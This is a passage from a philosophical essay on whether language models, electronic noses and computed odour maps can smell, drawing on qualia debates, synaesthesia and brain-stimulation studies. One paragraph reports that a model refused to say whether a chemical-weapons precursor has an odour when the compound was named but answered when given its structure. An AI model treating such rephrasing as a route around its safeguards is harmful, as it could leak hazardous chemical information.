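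In *Investigating the relation between Semantic Space and Olfactory Perceptions using Language Models*, Kurfalı, Herman and colleagues pointed to another obstacle, the lack of a dedicated vocabulary for smell in most languages. Their full study appeared in 2025. According to Makri and colleagues, it compared three generations of language models on three sets of human data about odours. GPT-4o did best, particularly when the human data also came from judgements about words. It may have learned how people talk about smells better than how the smells compare.

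In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and three small Gemma models to draw maps of odours. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair among 160 odorants, and compared the ratings with data from a panel of people who had smelled the odorants. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.332, so its ratings accounted for only about a ninth of the variation in the panel's. A second map showed 75 essential oils. Lemon, sweet orange and grapefruit lay close together on it, as did three floral oils and three woody ones. This looked more impressive than the first result, but a model could put lemon next to grapefruit simply because both are citrus fruits.

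Smell may not be a special case. According to Makri and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 concepts and found that the models matched people less well on sensory features than on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and least well on movement features. Training on images improved the match for sensory features but not for movement features. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT models rated how strongly words are tied to each sense. Larger models came closer to people, but even the closest model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

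### What a model's word is worth

Noema's *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell* looks at one of the news stories with headlines saying that AI can taste or smell. It finds that the language model had only repeated human associations from its training data, such as linking sweet tastes with round shapes and the color pink.

The same explanation would cover a model that wrote "I love the smell of coffee". When a person says this, listeners take it as evidence that the person has smelled coffee, because they assume the smell is part of why the person says it. But a model could write the sentence because a very large number of people have written ones like it, and it would probably do so whether or not it had ever smelled anything.

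A model's statement "I am an AI and cannot smell" is no better as evidence than a claim that it can. Its developers may have trained it to give that answer, presumably without first finding out whether it was true. Makri and colleagues found a small example of how training can stop a model from giving an answer it is able to give. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether a precursor of chemical weapons has an odour when the question named the compound, but it answered correctly when given the molecule's structure. The researchers could therefore show that the refusal was not due to ignorance by asking in another way, but nobody has a similar check for whether a model smells anything.

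High scores have the same weakness as a model's statements, since the model can get the right answers from people who smelled the molecules. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that if Mary could reason perfectly, she might be able to answer every question about red before leaving her room. Seeing red would then at most make her faster, and her score would be the same with or without the experience. Chalmers also notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without image processing did about equally well on standardised tests.

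Low scores do not show that experience is missing either. A baby can presumably smell coffee but could not answer any of the benchmark's questions. Most adults can smell without knowing which receptors a molecule activates.

### Could a mind without senses think?

A critic might say that all this is irrelevant because a language model cannot think about coffee at all. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, and he and others answered that the symbols would have to be connected to the world through the senses. If thought also requires senses, and a language model has none, it does not think.

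Chalmers argues that thought does not require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. Avicenna, an eleventh-century philosopher, described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his sight blocked and his limbs apart so that he feels nothing. Avicenna held that the man would still know that he existed. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if somebody uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore prefers the example of an artificial system that has no senses and thinks about arithmetic. He sees no contradiction in such a system, so he thinks it is reasonable to regard it as possible unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

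One possible reason is that all concepts are partly sensory, which is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. Scientists might also discover that human thinking always depends on a process that requires senses. Chalmers replies that even then, a system that did everything else thinking involves would be so close to a thinker that the difference would hardly matter. That reply will not satisfy someone who believes the missing process is what makes thought meaningful, and Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never learn to think.

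A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself. If it could also exchange text with people, it could learn about particular things such as water or Barack Obama, because the words it received would trace back to people who had encountered those things. A language model's use of the word "ammonia" likewise traces back to people who have smelled ammonia, which may be enough for the model to refer to the smell, if it can refer to anything. But Chalmers thinks such a thinker could have sensory concepts such as red only partially, as Mary does in her room.

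Chalmers adds that a program can write out an image file as text, and a language model can process that text much as another model processes the image. It is hard to say why only one of the two should count as seeing, and he is tentatively inclined to count the text version as a sort of sensing too. The same could apply to smell if someone gave a model a gas sensor's readings as a list of numbers. It would not apply to a sentence saying that coffee smells slightly burnt, because the sentence leaves out nearly everything the sensor recorded.

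### The experience of thinking

A being without senses might think and still have no experience. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, explores the view that thinking can be an experience by itself, without any sensory experience. Some philosophers deny that thinking feels like anything, or say that its only feel comes from the mental images and inner speech that go with it. Others accept that thinking has a feel of its own but hold that it never occurs without some sensory experience.

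The usual argument compares two people who hear the same English sentence, only one of whom understands English. Their experiences seem to differ even though the sounds are the same, so understanding seems to have a feel. But the philosopher Joseph Levine pointed out that both people are hearing something, so the example cannot show that this feel could occur without any sensation.

Turner therefore cites meditators, some of whom report being conscious with no sights, sounds or other contents at all, or being aware only of a thought. These reports could be mistaken, and a state with no contents may not count as thinking. Turner also uses the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state becomes conscious when a person has a thought about being in it. Rosenthal holds that this thought is enough even if the state it describes does not exist, so an experience would not need an underlying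 sensation. Turner claims only that if the meditators or Rosenthal are right, thinking could be an experience without any sensation.

From there, Turner infers that consciousness does not require sensory processing, and that a conscious machine would not need a body. This assumes that machines can be conscious at all, which biological naturalists deny. The inference also has a gap, because people might need their senses to become conscious, even if an adult can later have an experience of pure thought. Turner replies that anyone who believes this needs to explain why. That seems too quick, since many abilities depend on things during development that they don't need later.

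Even if Turner is right and a language model has experiences of thinking, it would not know how coffee smells, because the experience of following a proof is nothing like the smell of coffee. On Lee's account, it could at most understand a map of smells as a map of experiences, which a machine with no experience could not do.

Rosenthal's theory leaves one odd way around this. If the thought that one is smelling coffee is enough for the experience, a model might have the experience just by having the thought. The words "I smell coffee" would presumably not be enough, because the thought would have to represent the smell itself, and most philosophers who believe in phenomenal concepts would say that the model lacks the concept. Ball could not make that objection, because he thinks that people can have such concepts without the experience. But this looks unlikely to work, because Chandra sincerely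 believed as a child that he could smell, and he still did not experience any smells.

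## Electronic noses and computed maps of odour

Language models learn about smells only from words. An electronic nose has chemical sensors, so it responds directly to the air around it. Some programs predict from a molecule's structure how it will smell to people. Both come closer to smelling than a language model does, though in different ways, and it is not obvious that either smells anything.

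### From air to a label

Researchers at Ohio State University and Zhejiang Laboratory in China presented the Scentronic prototype in October 2026. It recognises five odours: coffee, beer, red wine, orange and chocolate cake. According to La Nación's *Una nariz electrónica con IA permite recrear olores o sabores*, the device's six sensors use metal oxides, whose electrical properties change when certain gases reach them.

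If someone puts a cup of coffee in front of the device, molecules from the coffee reach all six sensors. Each sensor responds to many gases, not only those from coffee, and to some more strongly than others, so the six electrical signals vary together. The device converts the signals into numbers and passes them to a program. The researchers have already trained this program on labelled samples, so it has learned which patterns tend to come from coffee and which from beer. It chooses the label that best fits the new pattern.

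A human nose also relies on combining responses, though it has about 400 types of receptor. The artificial sensors are less dependable as well. Newswise's *How to make electronic noses smell better* lists their main weaknesses: they respond to everything in a mixture at once, their responses drift as the materials age, and two sensors of the same type may respond differently to the same gas.

La Nación reports that the program chose the right label every time in laboratory tests. ABC Color's *Crean una 'nariz electrónica' que transmite olores a distancia* (2026) says the test also involved a flavour-simulating cup, but both accounts attribute the perfect score to the electronic nose. The score is less impressive than it sounds, because five such different odours are fairly easy to separate. A program with only five labels would also have to give one of them to any other odour, such as tea,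 unless its designers added "none of these". A device from Berkeley had the harder task of recognising various foods and telling whether some of them were fresh or had been left out for a day or two. With 16 sensors it was right 92.6 per cent of the time, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Berkeley's new electronic nose recognizes food odors and signs of spoilage*.

Scentronic also includes a wristband or necklace. The electronic nose sends it information about the odour over the internet, and it sprays a matching fragrance from a small reservoir. No molecules from the coffee reach the wearer. Discover Magazine reports that 14 volunteers tried this (La Nación says 16) and correctly named single odours 73 per cent of the time and pairs of odours 71 per cent of the time. They judged an odour's strength on a scale of one to five with about 56 per cent accuracy. One of the researchers told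 WOWO, an Indiana radio station, that the volunteers differed a good deal in how strong they found the same odour.

The volunteers made more mistakes than the machine, but they took a different test, in which they had to recognise an imitation of coffee that may not have been very good. Yet they are the only participants in the experiment whom anyone would confidently describe as smelling coffee, including those who called it cake. A high score for naming odours is therefore weak evidence that a machine smells them.

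The program's labels are also interchangeable. If the researchers had swapped "beer" and "orange" during training, the program would have learned just as easily. Its answer, "coffee", does not show that coffee smells more like chocolate cake than like an orange, which most people would notice at once. To capture that, a machine needs a map of how smells compare.

### A map computed from molecules

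In the WIRED article *This Startup Is Using AI to Unearth New Smells*, the smell researcher Joel Mainland complains that people can arrange colours on a wheel and sounds by frequency but have never had a good way to arrange smells. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Brian Lee and colleagues, including Mainland, published an attempt to provide one, which they called the principal odor map.

Their program is a graph neural network. It starts with a diagram of a molecule, called a graph, in which each atom is a point and each bond is a line between two points. It gives each atom a list of numbers that records facts such as whether the atom is carbon or oxygen. It then adjusts each atom's list using the lists of the atoms bonded to it, and repeats this several times so that each list comes to reflect the atom's surroundings. Finally, it combines the lists into one for the whole molecule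 and uses this to predict which words people would choose to describe the smell.

The program learns from molecules that people have already smelled and described. The Conversation's *AI is cracking a hard problem* gives the example of vanillin, which people tend to describe with words like "sweet" and "dessert". Training adjusts the program after each bad guess, much as it does for programs that map words by their neighbours, so molecules that people describe in similar words end up close together on the map. But this program can also place a molecule that nobody has described.

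To test the map, the researchers had a trained panel smell 400 molecules that were new to the program, then compared the panel's average descriptions with the program's predictions. According to ScentVerdict, a perfume directory, the program came closer to the panel's average than the median panellist did. IO+'s *Move over, fragrance house's odor specialists* reports that this happened in 53 per cent of tests. Its headline also includes "three times better", but 53 per cent is not much more than half. The Monell Chemical Senses Center, which took part in the research, was more careful in *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023), which credits the program with human-level skill at describing "in words" how chemicals might smell.

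Treating the panel's average as the right answer also gives the program an advantage. Panellists have different receptors, so one may accurately report a soapy smell where the others report a fresh one, and lose points for disagreeing. The program, as far as anyone knows, has no experience of its own to report, so it can simply predict the average.

The map does less well with molecules that are alike in structure but different in smell. When the researchers tested such molecules, the program was right half the time, according to The Spoon's *The idea of smell-o-vision has been around for over a century*. Mixtures have proved more manageable. Makri and colleagues, who found that language models were very poor at comparing blends, cite an extension of the map called POMMIX, whose estimates of how alike two mixtures smell correlated with people's judgements at 0.779. The program made these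 estimates without sensing anything, and they account for about 60 per cent of the variation in the judgements.

### Osmo's claims

Osmo, a company that grew out of this research at Google, says its latest model recognises smells and tells them apart about as well as an average person, and composes fragrances about as well as a novice perfumer. MIT Technology Review published an article about the model in November 2026, and Inc. Russia summarises the main claims.

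The model depends on many human judgements of smell. In a laboratory near Newark airport, about 30 specialists sniff samples and describe them with words such as "nutty", "peachy" and "marine". About 70 trained annotators in the United States and elsewhere also rate smells. Instruments analyse the samples, so the model can learn which molecules, at which concentrations, go with which words. Osmo says it has collected over 10 million human judgements. Earlier databases held fewer than 200,000, according to *ИИ получил ещё одно необычное «чувство» — обоняние* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT.

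The journalist asked Osmo's founder, Alex Wiltschko, to demonstrate the model with a fragrance that smelled like a Portuguese custard tart and would appeal to men aged 18 to 23. Within minutes the model proposed three formulas with creamy, coconut and fruity notes. Osmo has a robot that mixes such formulas. The company says its model beat the in-house perfumers of one of the world's largest consumer goods companies, but Inc. Russia and iXBT both note that the article gives no independent confirmation or details of the test. Without them, the significance of the result cannot yet be assessed.

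Avery Gilbert, a smell scientist who had criticised Osmo before, told MIT Technology Review that he doubted some of the company's claims. In *The Great and Powerful Os(mo)*, he thought it odd that a company selling advanced AI should rely so heavily on human sniffers. This seems less odd given that Osmo wants to predict how things smell to people. Only people can report that, so a model of human smell has to get the information from them at some point. When the model describes a molecule as peachy, the word therefore comes from other people's reports of what they smelled, as it would if a chatbot used it.

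Michael Schmuker, formerly a professor of neural computation, regards the technology as a serious achievement but thinks it takes too little account of context. His example, which Amar Ujala's *एआई* (2026) repeats, is that Camembert and a used nappy give off some of the same molecules, yet people tell them apart at once from the situation. It is hard to say whether the same molecules smell different on a cheeseboard, in which case no map drawn from molecules alone can place the smell, or whether they smell the same and people just react differently.

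### Spearmint and caraway

Machines can also miss differences that are easy to smell. The Analytical Scientist's *What If Computers Could Smell?* describes the standard method for analysing the molecules in a smell, whose equipment Osmo's chemists would like to shrink to the size of a coin. One instrument separates the mixture into its compounds, and a mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules of each compound and measures the masses of the charged pieces. Chemists can identify a great many compounds by the resulting pattern of masses, called a mass spectrum.

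Carvone has two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. One smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Both consist of the same atoms joined in the same order, so they break into pieces of the same masses, and an ordinary mass spectrum does not distinguish them. The nose can tell them apart because its receptor proteins are also handed, so one form of carvone may fit a given receptor better than the other.

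The same difficulty can arise for a map that a program computes from molecular graphs. The two mirror-image forms have the same atoms and bonds, so the program must predict the same smell for both unless its designers also record how the atoms are arranged in space. Makri and colleagues used a notation that records this. Chemists can separate the two forms by passing them through a tube with a coating that has its own handedness and holds one form back longer.

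Earlier, a receptor seemed to matter only for the signal it sends, so a signal from another source might do just as well. Carvone shows that the signal must also differ between the substances to be told apart, because later processing cannot separate two substances that produce identical signals. A machine with only an ordinary mass spectrometer could not respond to one form of carvone with a sensation of spearmint and to the other with a sensation of caraway, however conscious it was. It could perhaps still have both sensations if something else set them off. It might even recognise real spearmint and caraway, because the plants contain other compounds in different amounts.

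One remedy is to copy the nose's receptors more closely. *Machine Olfaction and Embedded AI Are Shaping the New Global Sensing Industry* (Mershin, Stefanou and colleagues, 2025) discusses sensors that contain smell receptors from mammals. Several of the researchers work for a company in this business, so they have an interest in its success. Such a sensor could in principle detect the same differences between odours as a nose, but its designers would still decide what the machine did with them.

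### Dennett's wine taster

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Daniel Dennett imagined a winery that replaces its tasters with a machine. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, and the machine prints a chemical analysis and the sort of comment a wine critic might write. It might well beat people on tests of accuracy and consistency. Most readers will still feel that it does not taste the wine, because it has no qualia. Dennett described the machine to bring out this feeling, which he argued against in the rest of the paper.

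One of Dennett's arguments concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have worked for the same brand for years and no longer enjoy its coffee. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever, but he has become harder to please. Sanborn says his standards have not changed, but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett thought that neither man could tell whether he was right just by attending to his experience, because either change could leave him drinking the same coffee without enjoying it. He concluded that there is no good reason to believe in a taste that stays the same, or changes, independently of how the taster reacts to it.

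Schmuker's Camembert example raises the same problem. If nobody can tell whether context changes the smell itself or only the reaction to it, the smell and the reaction may be less separate than they seem.

If Dennett is right, the wine machine differs from a taster only in having fewer reactions. It does not remember a holiday when it analyses a Pinot, want another glass, or put the glass down after one sip. Engineers could add such reactions one by one, and there would be no final ingredient left over. (A machine that had all of them would be a functional duplicate of the taster, a case that comes up with brains rebuilt in silicon.)

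The usual reply is that Chase and Sanborn have only a memory problem. They cannot compare today's coffee with how it tasted when they started the job, but each is tasting something now, which the machine is not. This reply seems right, though limited. Dennett's example is strong evidence against qualia that nobody can be mistaken about. But someone who uses "quale" to mean only the felt quality of an experience can accept that people make mistakes about their own qualia, particularly over several years.

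On the other hand, the reply does not show that the machine lacks anything beyond the reactions, because it assumes that tasting is something more than them, which Dennett denied. The dispute also matters less for existing machines than it might seem. Scentronic has hardly any of the reactions, so Dennett and his critics can agree that it does not smell coffee, though for different reasons.

### The missing shade of blue

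Structuralists about qualia hold that an experience is the smell of coffee because of how it relates to other experiences, such as being similar to the smell of cocoa and very different from that of lemon. If they are right, a good enough map of smells would determine what each one is like.

David Hume's missing shade of blue is an early example of using such a map. Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If the other shades are laid out in order from deepest to lightest, the man will notice a larger gap between two neighbours than between the others. Hume thought the man could then imagine the missing shade. This contradicted Hume's principle that every simple idea comes from an earlier experience, but he considered the exception too unusual to justify changing the principle.

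Someone who knows lemons and grapefruit might likewise imagine a citrus fruit that smells somewhere between them. A missing smell is harder to fill in than a missing shade of blue, because shades of blue can be arranged in a line, while smells differ in many ways at once. On a flat map, the distances from three known points are enough to locate a fourth, provided the three are not in a line. Each further dimension requires another known point. Since smell involves 400 types of receptor, locating a new smell might require a great many known ones.

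Hume's man also knows more than the missing shade's position, because he has seen the neighbouring shades. Macpherson, in *Novel Colour Experiences and their Implications*, reports that most people say they cannot picture any colour other than those they have seen, and can only think in the abstract that there might be one. Someone born without smell, such as Kartik Chandra, doesn't know even the neighbouring smells, so he could memorise the whole map and still be unable to imagine a single smell on it.

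So someone can learn from a position on the map what a new smell is like only if they already know some of the others. The position might still determine the smell's quality. A map could be consistent with only one set of smells even if nobody could work out from the map what they were.

### Swapping two smells

One test of this is whether two smells could swap places without changing the map. If they could, the map would not determine which smell was which.

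Suppose a map of smells uses the distance between two smells to represent how different they seem. In an invented example, orange and lemon are 2 apart, and each is 5 from coffee. Now suppose that oranges smell to Tom the way lemons smell to Ruth, and lemons smell to Tom the way oranges smell to Ruth, while coffee smells the same to both of them. Ruth and Tom will both say that oranges and lemons are alike and that coffee is equally far from each. They will agree on every comparison, so no question about similarity can reveal the swap.

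We can then add a fourth smell, D, which might be marmalade. Ruth finds it slightly closer to orange (a distance of 3) than to lemon (4). Marmalade smells the same to Tom as to Ruth, but his smells of orange and lemon are swapped relative to hers, so he finds it closer to lemon.

| Pair of smells | Distance for Ruth | Distance for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and lemon | 2 | 2 |
| Orange and coffee | 5 | 5 |
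| Lemon and coffee | 5 | 5 |
| Orange and marmalade | 3 | 4 |
| Lemon and marmalade | 4 | 3 |

Someone can now detect the swap by asking them both about marmalade. Marmalade's distance from coffee doesn't help, because neither of those smells was swapped. Any reshuffling of these four smells changes at least one of the distances between them.

The three-smell map had a symmetry that allowed the swap, and the fourth smell broke that symmetry. Real maps tend to be lopsided too. Macpherson explains that the colours roughly form a sphere, with black and white, red and green, and blue and yellow at opposite ends of three axes. Rotating a perfect sphere could replace every colour with another without changing any of the distances between them. But when researchers space the colours by how different they look, they get an irregular solid, so a rotation would put some colours at the wrong distances.

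The test is hard to carry out for smells. Ruth and Tom have different receptors, and people's ratings vary from day to day, so a difference between ratings of 3 and 4 could easily be noise. A researcher would need many smells and many comparisons before suspecting a swap, but the test is possible in principle. With enough smells, each would probably have a place that no other could fill without changing the map. Structuralists conclude that the map then determines every quality on it, so two beings with exactly the same map would experience the same smells.

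### Other qualities in the same places

The example shows that the four smells cannot trade places with one another, but the structuralist also needs to show that nothing other than a smell could take any of those places. Someone could choose four musical notes that seem as different from one another as the four smells do. If Tom heard those notes whenever Ruth smelled the fruit, the coffee and the marmalade, his answers would match hers for every pair.

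Macpherson makes the same point about colour, where the science is much further along. Researchers can map colours from people's judgements of how they look, or from how the eye and brain combine signals from three types of light-sensitive cell. The two maps have the same structure, and she considers this match one of the great successes of the field. Some philosophers take it as a reason to think that colour experiences are states of the visual system. But she points out that the match explains only how colours are related. "An entirely different set of qualities" with the same relations would fit the physiology just as well, so why red looks the way it does is still unexplained.

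A structuralist can answer that four notes fit the map only because it is so small. Smells are also related to tastes, to hunger and disgust, and to everything else a person feels. A note does not make ham taste better or put anyone off milk. Once the map includes all these relations, perhaps only smells will fit it. The critic can then imagine replacing everything on the larger map at once, including tastes and feelings, with qualities that nobody has ever had. It is hard to judge whether this is possible. Nobody could detect the change. The structuralist will take this as a sign that there is no real difference, and the critic will take it as a sign that similarity judgements do not capture everything about an experience.

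Applying structuralism to machines raises a simpler problem. Four villages could lie 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart in the same pattern as the fruit, the coffee and the marmalade, but their positions would not give them a smell. A structuralist therefore has to say that the map fixes a quality only when the things on it are experiences. The principal odor map places molecules according to how people describe their smell, and its coordinates are numbers in a computer. The numbers have the right sort of pattern, but so do the villages, so we would need some other reason to think that any of the numbers is a smell.

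The map would matter a good deal if a machine were conscious and its responses to odours felt like something to it. A structuralist could then compare the machine's map with a human one and say that coffee smells the same to the machine as to humans if the maps match. A machine that put both forms of carvone in the same place would fail this comparison, at least for spearmint and caraway.

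## Sensations that arise without the usual receptor

If a receptor only sends a signal, a person should be able to have the sensation when the signal comes from somewhere else. Lewis had to imagine a surgeon who could produce the taste of Vegemite directly in the brain. There are now several real cases of people who have sensations without the usual receptor, relay or body part, though all of them are less clear-cut than Lewis's example.

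### Martian colours

In synaesthesia, one experience automatically sets off another, so that a musical note or a printed number comes with a colour. Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001), in *Synaesthesia*, describe a partly colour-blind man who saw colours when he looked at numbers. His S-cones, the receptors that respond best to short wavelengths, were deficient, and he had trouble telling purples from blues. He said that some numbers had colours he could never see in the world, which he called "Martian colours".

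Signals from the cones normally travel to the back of the brain and then to V4, an area that processes colour. Next to V4 is an area that responds to the shapes of numbers and letters. Ramachandran and Hubbard think that these two areas have more connections than usual in synaesthetes, perhaps because a mutation stops the brain from pruning connections it had before birth. In foetal macaques, 70 to 90 per cent of the connections into V4 come from higher areas, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in adults. On their account, when the man sees a 5, activity in the number area spreads to V4. If V4 is largely innate, its cells can produce colours that his eyes have never been able to trigger.

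The explanation works only if synaesthetic colours are real experiences, and there is good evidence that they are. Ramachandran and Hubbard hid a triangle of 2s among 5s of the same colour. Most people can find the triangle only by checking the digits one at a time. Synaesthetes named the hidden shape up to 90 per cent of the time, about as well as other people do when the digits really are in different colours. Macquarie University's *'Mind-reading' test validates remarkable world of synaesthetes* describes a later experiment in which a program learned to tell from brain activity whether a synaesthete was looking at a red or a green shape. The program could then tell whether the synaesthete was seeing a grey letter as red or as green.

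But these tests cannot show that a colour is new to the person who sees it, because a synaesthete could find the triangle just as easily if the 2s looked a familiar orange. The claim that the Martian colours were new rests on one man's report.

He also had a good deal of colour vision. His other cones had presumably been sending signals to V4 all his life, and someone who has seen reds and blues may already be close to having an idea of purple. A synaesthete who, like Knut Nordby, had no colour vision at all would be a much better test.

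Some synaesthetes with normal colour vision also say that their number colours look "weird" or "alien". Ramachandran and Hubbard suggest that the extra connections may be imprecise, or that the signal skips early stages of processing that normally contribute to how a colour looks. If so, the colour-blind man may have seen something that nobody sees with their eyes, rather than the purple that other people see.

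Ramachandran and Hubbard (2003), in *The Phenomenology of Synaesthesia*, conclude that the quale, or felt quality, of a colour depends on the whole pattern of brain activity, including the early stages of visual processing, and not only on activity in the colour area V4. A signal from another source can produce a colour, but it may therefore have to imitate the eye's signal quite closely to produce the same colour.

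The reverse case is an artist who saw colours when he heard musical tones. After a truck hit his car, brain damage left him colour-blind, and the tones lost their colours too. Ramachandran and Hubbard suspect that damage to a single area caused both losses. The colour-blind synaesthete had reported extra colours despite lacking part of the normal input. Two patients are not many, but together they suggest that the brain's colour areas matter more to the experience than the cones do.

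### How to check a report of a new colour

Fiona Macpherson discusses such cases in her survey of new colour experiences. She calls a hue "novel" only if people with normal colour vision do not see it in ordinary conditions. If the colour-blind man saw ordinary purple, it was new only to him, which she thinks would be exciting for him but not particularly interesting to philosophers. For the argument from sensory experience, though, this possibility is more interesting than a novel hue, because he would have had a familiar human sensation without the usual receptor for it.

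Macpherson is cautious about the synaesthetes' reports and says more detailed descriptions of these colours would be very helpful. She also explains that researchers disagree about what colour-blind people see. People who are colour-blind in only one eye can compare what each eye sees, but their reports vary widely. The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert argue that people who lack one type of cone see none of the colours that others see, only less specific ones. It is hard to say what the synaesthete was missing without knowing what his ordinary blue looked like.

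A matching test would help. Macpherson describes how one was used in a dispute over whether anyone can see a reddish green, a colour that the standard theory of colour vision rules out. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida showed people a red stripe next to a green one and used an eye-tracker to hold the border still on the retina. Receptors stop responding to an image that doesn't change, so the border fades and the brain fills in the gap. Some observers said the gap contained a colour they had never seen. Other researchers tried a similar experiment without an eye-tracker and asked people to adjust a patch until it matched the colour they saw. They chose an ordinary brown. A third team used an eye-tracker and made the red and green equally bright for each person, and six of seven observers reported the new colour. That team did not include a matching test, so its observers may still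 have seen an ordinary colour.

The colour-blind man could have tried to match his Martian colours in the same way. If he found a patch that looked the same to him, the colour would not be new. If no available colour matched, his claim would be much more convincing, though his colour might still differ from anyone else's purple. Restoring his missing receptors would let him compare them directly, and researchers have added light-sensitive pigments to the eyes of some animals.

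The reddish-green experiments indirectly support one of his claims. Participants said they could not imagine the colour beforehand but could afterwards. If they were right, people can learn what a colour is like even when they could not have seen it in ordinary light from an object.

### Smelling with an electrode

Researchers working on smell have come closer to doing what Lewis's surgeon does. In *Induction of smell through transethmoid electrical stimulation of the olfactory bulb*, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) recruited five people aged 43 to 72 who could smell normally. All five had previously had sinus surgery, which made it easier to place an electrode near the olfactory bulbs. While the participants were awake, the researchers passed the electrode up the nose, placed it against the thin bone near the bulbs and turned on a small current.

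Three of the five participants reported smells, which *Surgical Approaches for Possible Positions of an Olfactory Implant* describes as onion-like, antiseptic and sour, and fruity but bad. The researchers then temporarily took away these participants' sense of smell and repeated the stimulation, and the smells came back, so the participants are unlikely to have just noticed something in the air. However, recordings from the cortex could not confirm the smells, so the evidence again consists of the participants' reports.

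Electrodes further inside the brain can have the same effect. In *Stimulating and Recording Brain Signals in an Olfactory Context*, Mignot, Weise and colleagues (2026) studied people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Of the three patients who received stimulation, one smelled spinach when the researchers stimulated his right amygdala, which gets signals directly from the olfactory bulb. Another noticed a disgusting smell he could not identify when they stimulated his right temporal pole, an area near the front of the temporal lobe that is not part of the main smell pathway. The third smelled nothing. None of the three noticed anything when the researchers only pretended to turn on the current.

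The researchers gave each stimulation only once, so they could not check whether the spinach sensation would recur. The second patient's report has some independent support. When he smelled real peach and fish odours, activity increased at the same contact in the temporal pole where stimulation had produced the disgusting smell.

Most artificial smells are unpleasant. In an earlier study of 16 children with epilepsy, 11 reported smells when researchers stimulated the frontal lobe. Nine found the smell unpleasant, and the other two noticed something nicer, such as strawberries. Artificial smells are probably unpleasant because the current excites whatever nerve fibres are near the electrode, producing a pattern that may not match any ordinary odour. In rats, stimulating different points on the olfactory bulb produced different patterns of activity, so a device with many electrodes might be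 able to imitate specific odours.

Several teams are trying to build a device that would combine a gas sensor with electrodes on the lining of the nose, the olfactory bulb or the cortex. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes the bulb as more promising than the lining of the nose, where stimulation has not reliably produced clear smells, partly because the result depends on how much of the nose's own machinery has survived. According to *Comparison between olfactory bulb and olfactory tract implantations*, few studies have yet examined what people smell when researchers stimulate these targets.

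The gas sensor in such an implant would be an electronic nose, much like the one next to the coffee cup. A program connected to the sensor can print "coffee", and if the same sensor were connected to a person's olfactory bulb, it might one day let them smell coffee. What the sensor is made of could not explain why only the second case involved a smell, so the explanation would have to lie in what receives the signal.

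So far, these experiments show only that a working sense of smell can respond to an artificial signal. Holbrook's participants had been smelling things for decades and probably knew onions well. Mass Eye and Ear's *Electrical stimulation in the nose induces sense of smell to human subjects* (2018) compares a future implant with the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve, but warns that smell will be harder. *Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* adds that nobody knows how long after losing smell a person could still benefit. The size of the olfactory bulb also depends partly on how well a person can smell, so someone who has never smelled anything might have only a small one to stimulate.

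### Smell without visible bulbs

Some people may be able to smell without olfactory bulbs. *Human Olfaction without Apparent Olfactory Bulbs* (Weiss et al., 2020) reports the chance discovery of two healthy left-handed women whose brain scans showed no olfactory bulbs. Both women performed normally on tests of detecting, telling apart and naming odours. When they smelled something, activity in their piriform cortex, the main target of signals from the bulb, was about as extensive as in other people.

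The researchers then searched a public collection of scans from 1,113 people who had also taken a smell test. About 0.6 per cent of the women, and about 4 per cent of the left-handed women, could smell despite having no clear olfactory bulbs. None of the men had this combination.

Noam Sobel, who led the research, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the simplest explanation is that the women were born without bulbs. He thinks their brains formed the map of receptor types somewhere other than the bulb, where it is normally found. The researchers don't claim to know where, and Discover quotes them as saying "we don't know how they achieve this".

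The women may instead have bulbs that the scans missed. *Functional Connectivity of the Chemosenses* points out that the images may not have been detailed enough, and that two women were too few for a useful analysis of how their smell areas were connected. A very small or misplaced bulb might still be enough for a sense of smell.

Other evidence makes a second route somewhat more plausible but doesn't settle the matter. The Weizmann Institute, where Sobel works, mentions experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which rodents could still smell after researchers had removed their olfactory bulbs. Many scientists did not accept the results. *Clinical characteristics of 138 Chinese female patients with idiopathic hypogonadotropic hypogonadism* includes women with Kallmann syndrome, a disorder that affects both puberty and smell. All ten who could not smell at all had no visible bulbs or olfactory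 tracts, the fibres that lead from the bulbs into the brain. But at least 14 of the 22 who had a reduced sense of smell had no visible bulbs or tracts either. People with no visible bulbs on a scan therefore often cannot smell, but the scan does not reliably show whether a particular person can.

Having olfactory bulbs is not enough for a sense of smell either. *An Extremely Rare Cause of Isolated Congenital Anosmia* describes a patient born without a sense of smell despite having bulbs of normal size. The bulbs ended abruptly, and the scan showed no tracts connecting them to the rest of the brain.

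The two women Weiss studied had working receptors, so their cases are evidence about the pathway beyond the receptors, not about whether anyone can smell without them. If Sobel is right, an engineer building a machine that smells would not have to copy the olfactory bulb itself, only what the bulb and its replacement both do, though nobody can yet say exactly what that is.

### Hands that never existed

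All these people had used the sense in question for years, though the colour-blind man had used it only in part. The obvious reply is that the brain needs the receptor to set up the sensation but can reproduce it afterwards. The same reply applies to a patient of Ramachandran's who could see as a child but went completely blind at 40 from an eye disease. A few years later he began to see spots of light when something touched him.

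This reply usually applies to phantom limbs too, because most people who feel a missing arm once had one. But in *Beyond re-membering* (2000), Peter Brugger and colleagues studied a woman who was born without forearms or legs and had vivid sensations of all four limbs. She could never have received a signal from receptors in hands or feet.

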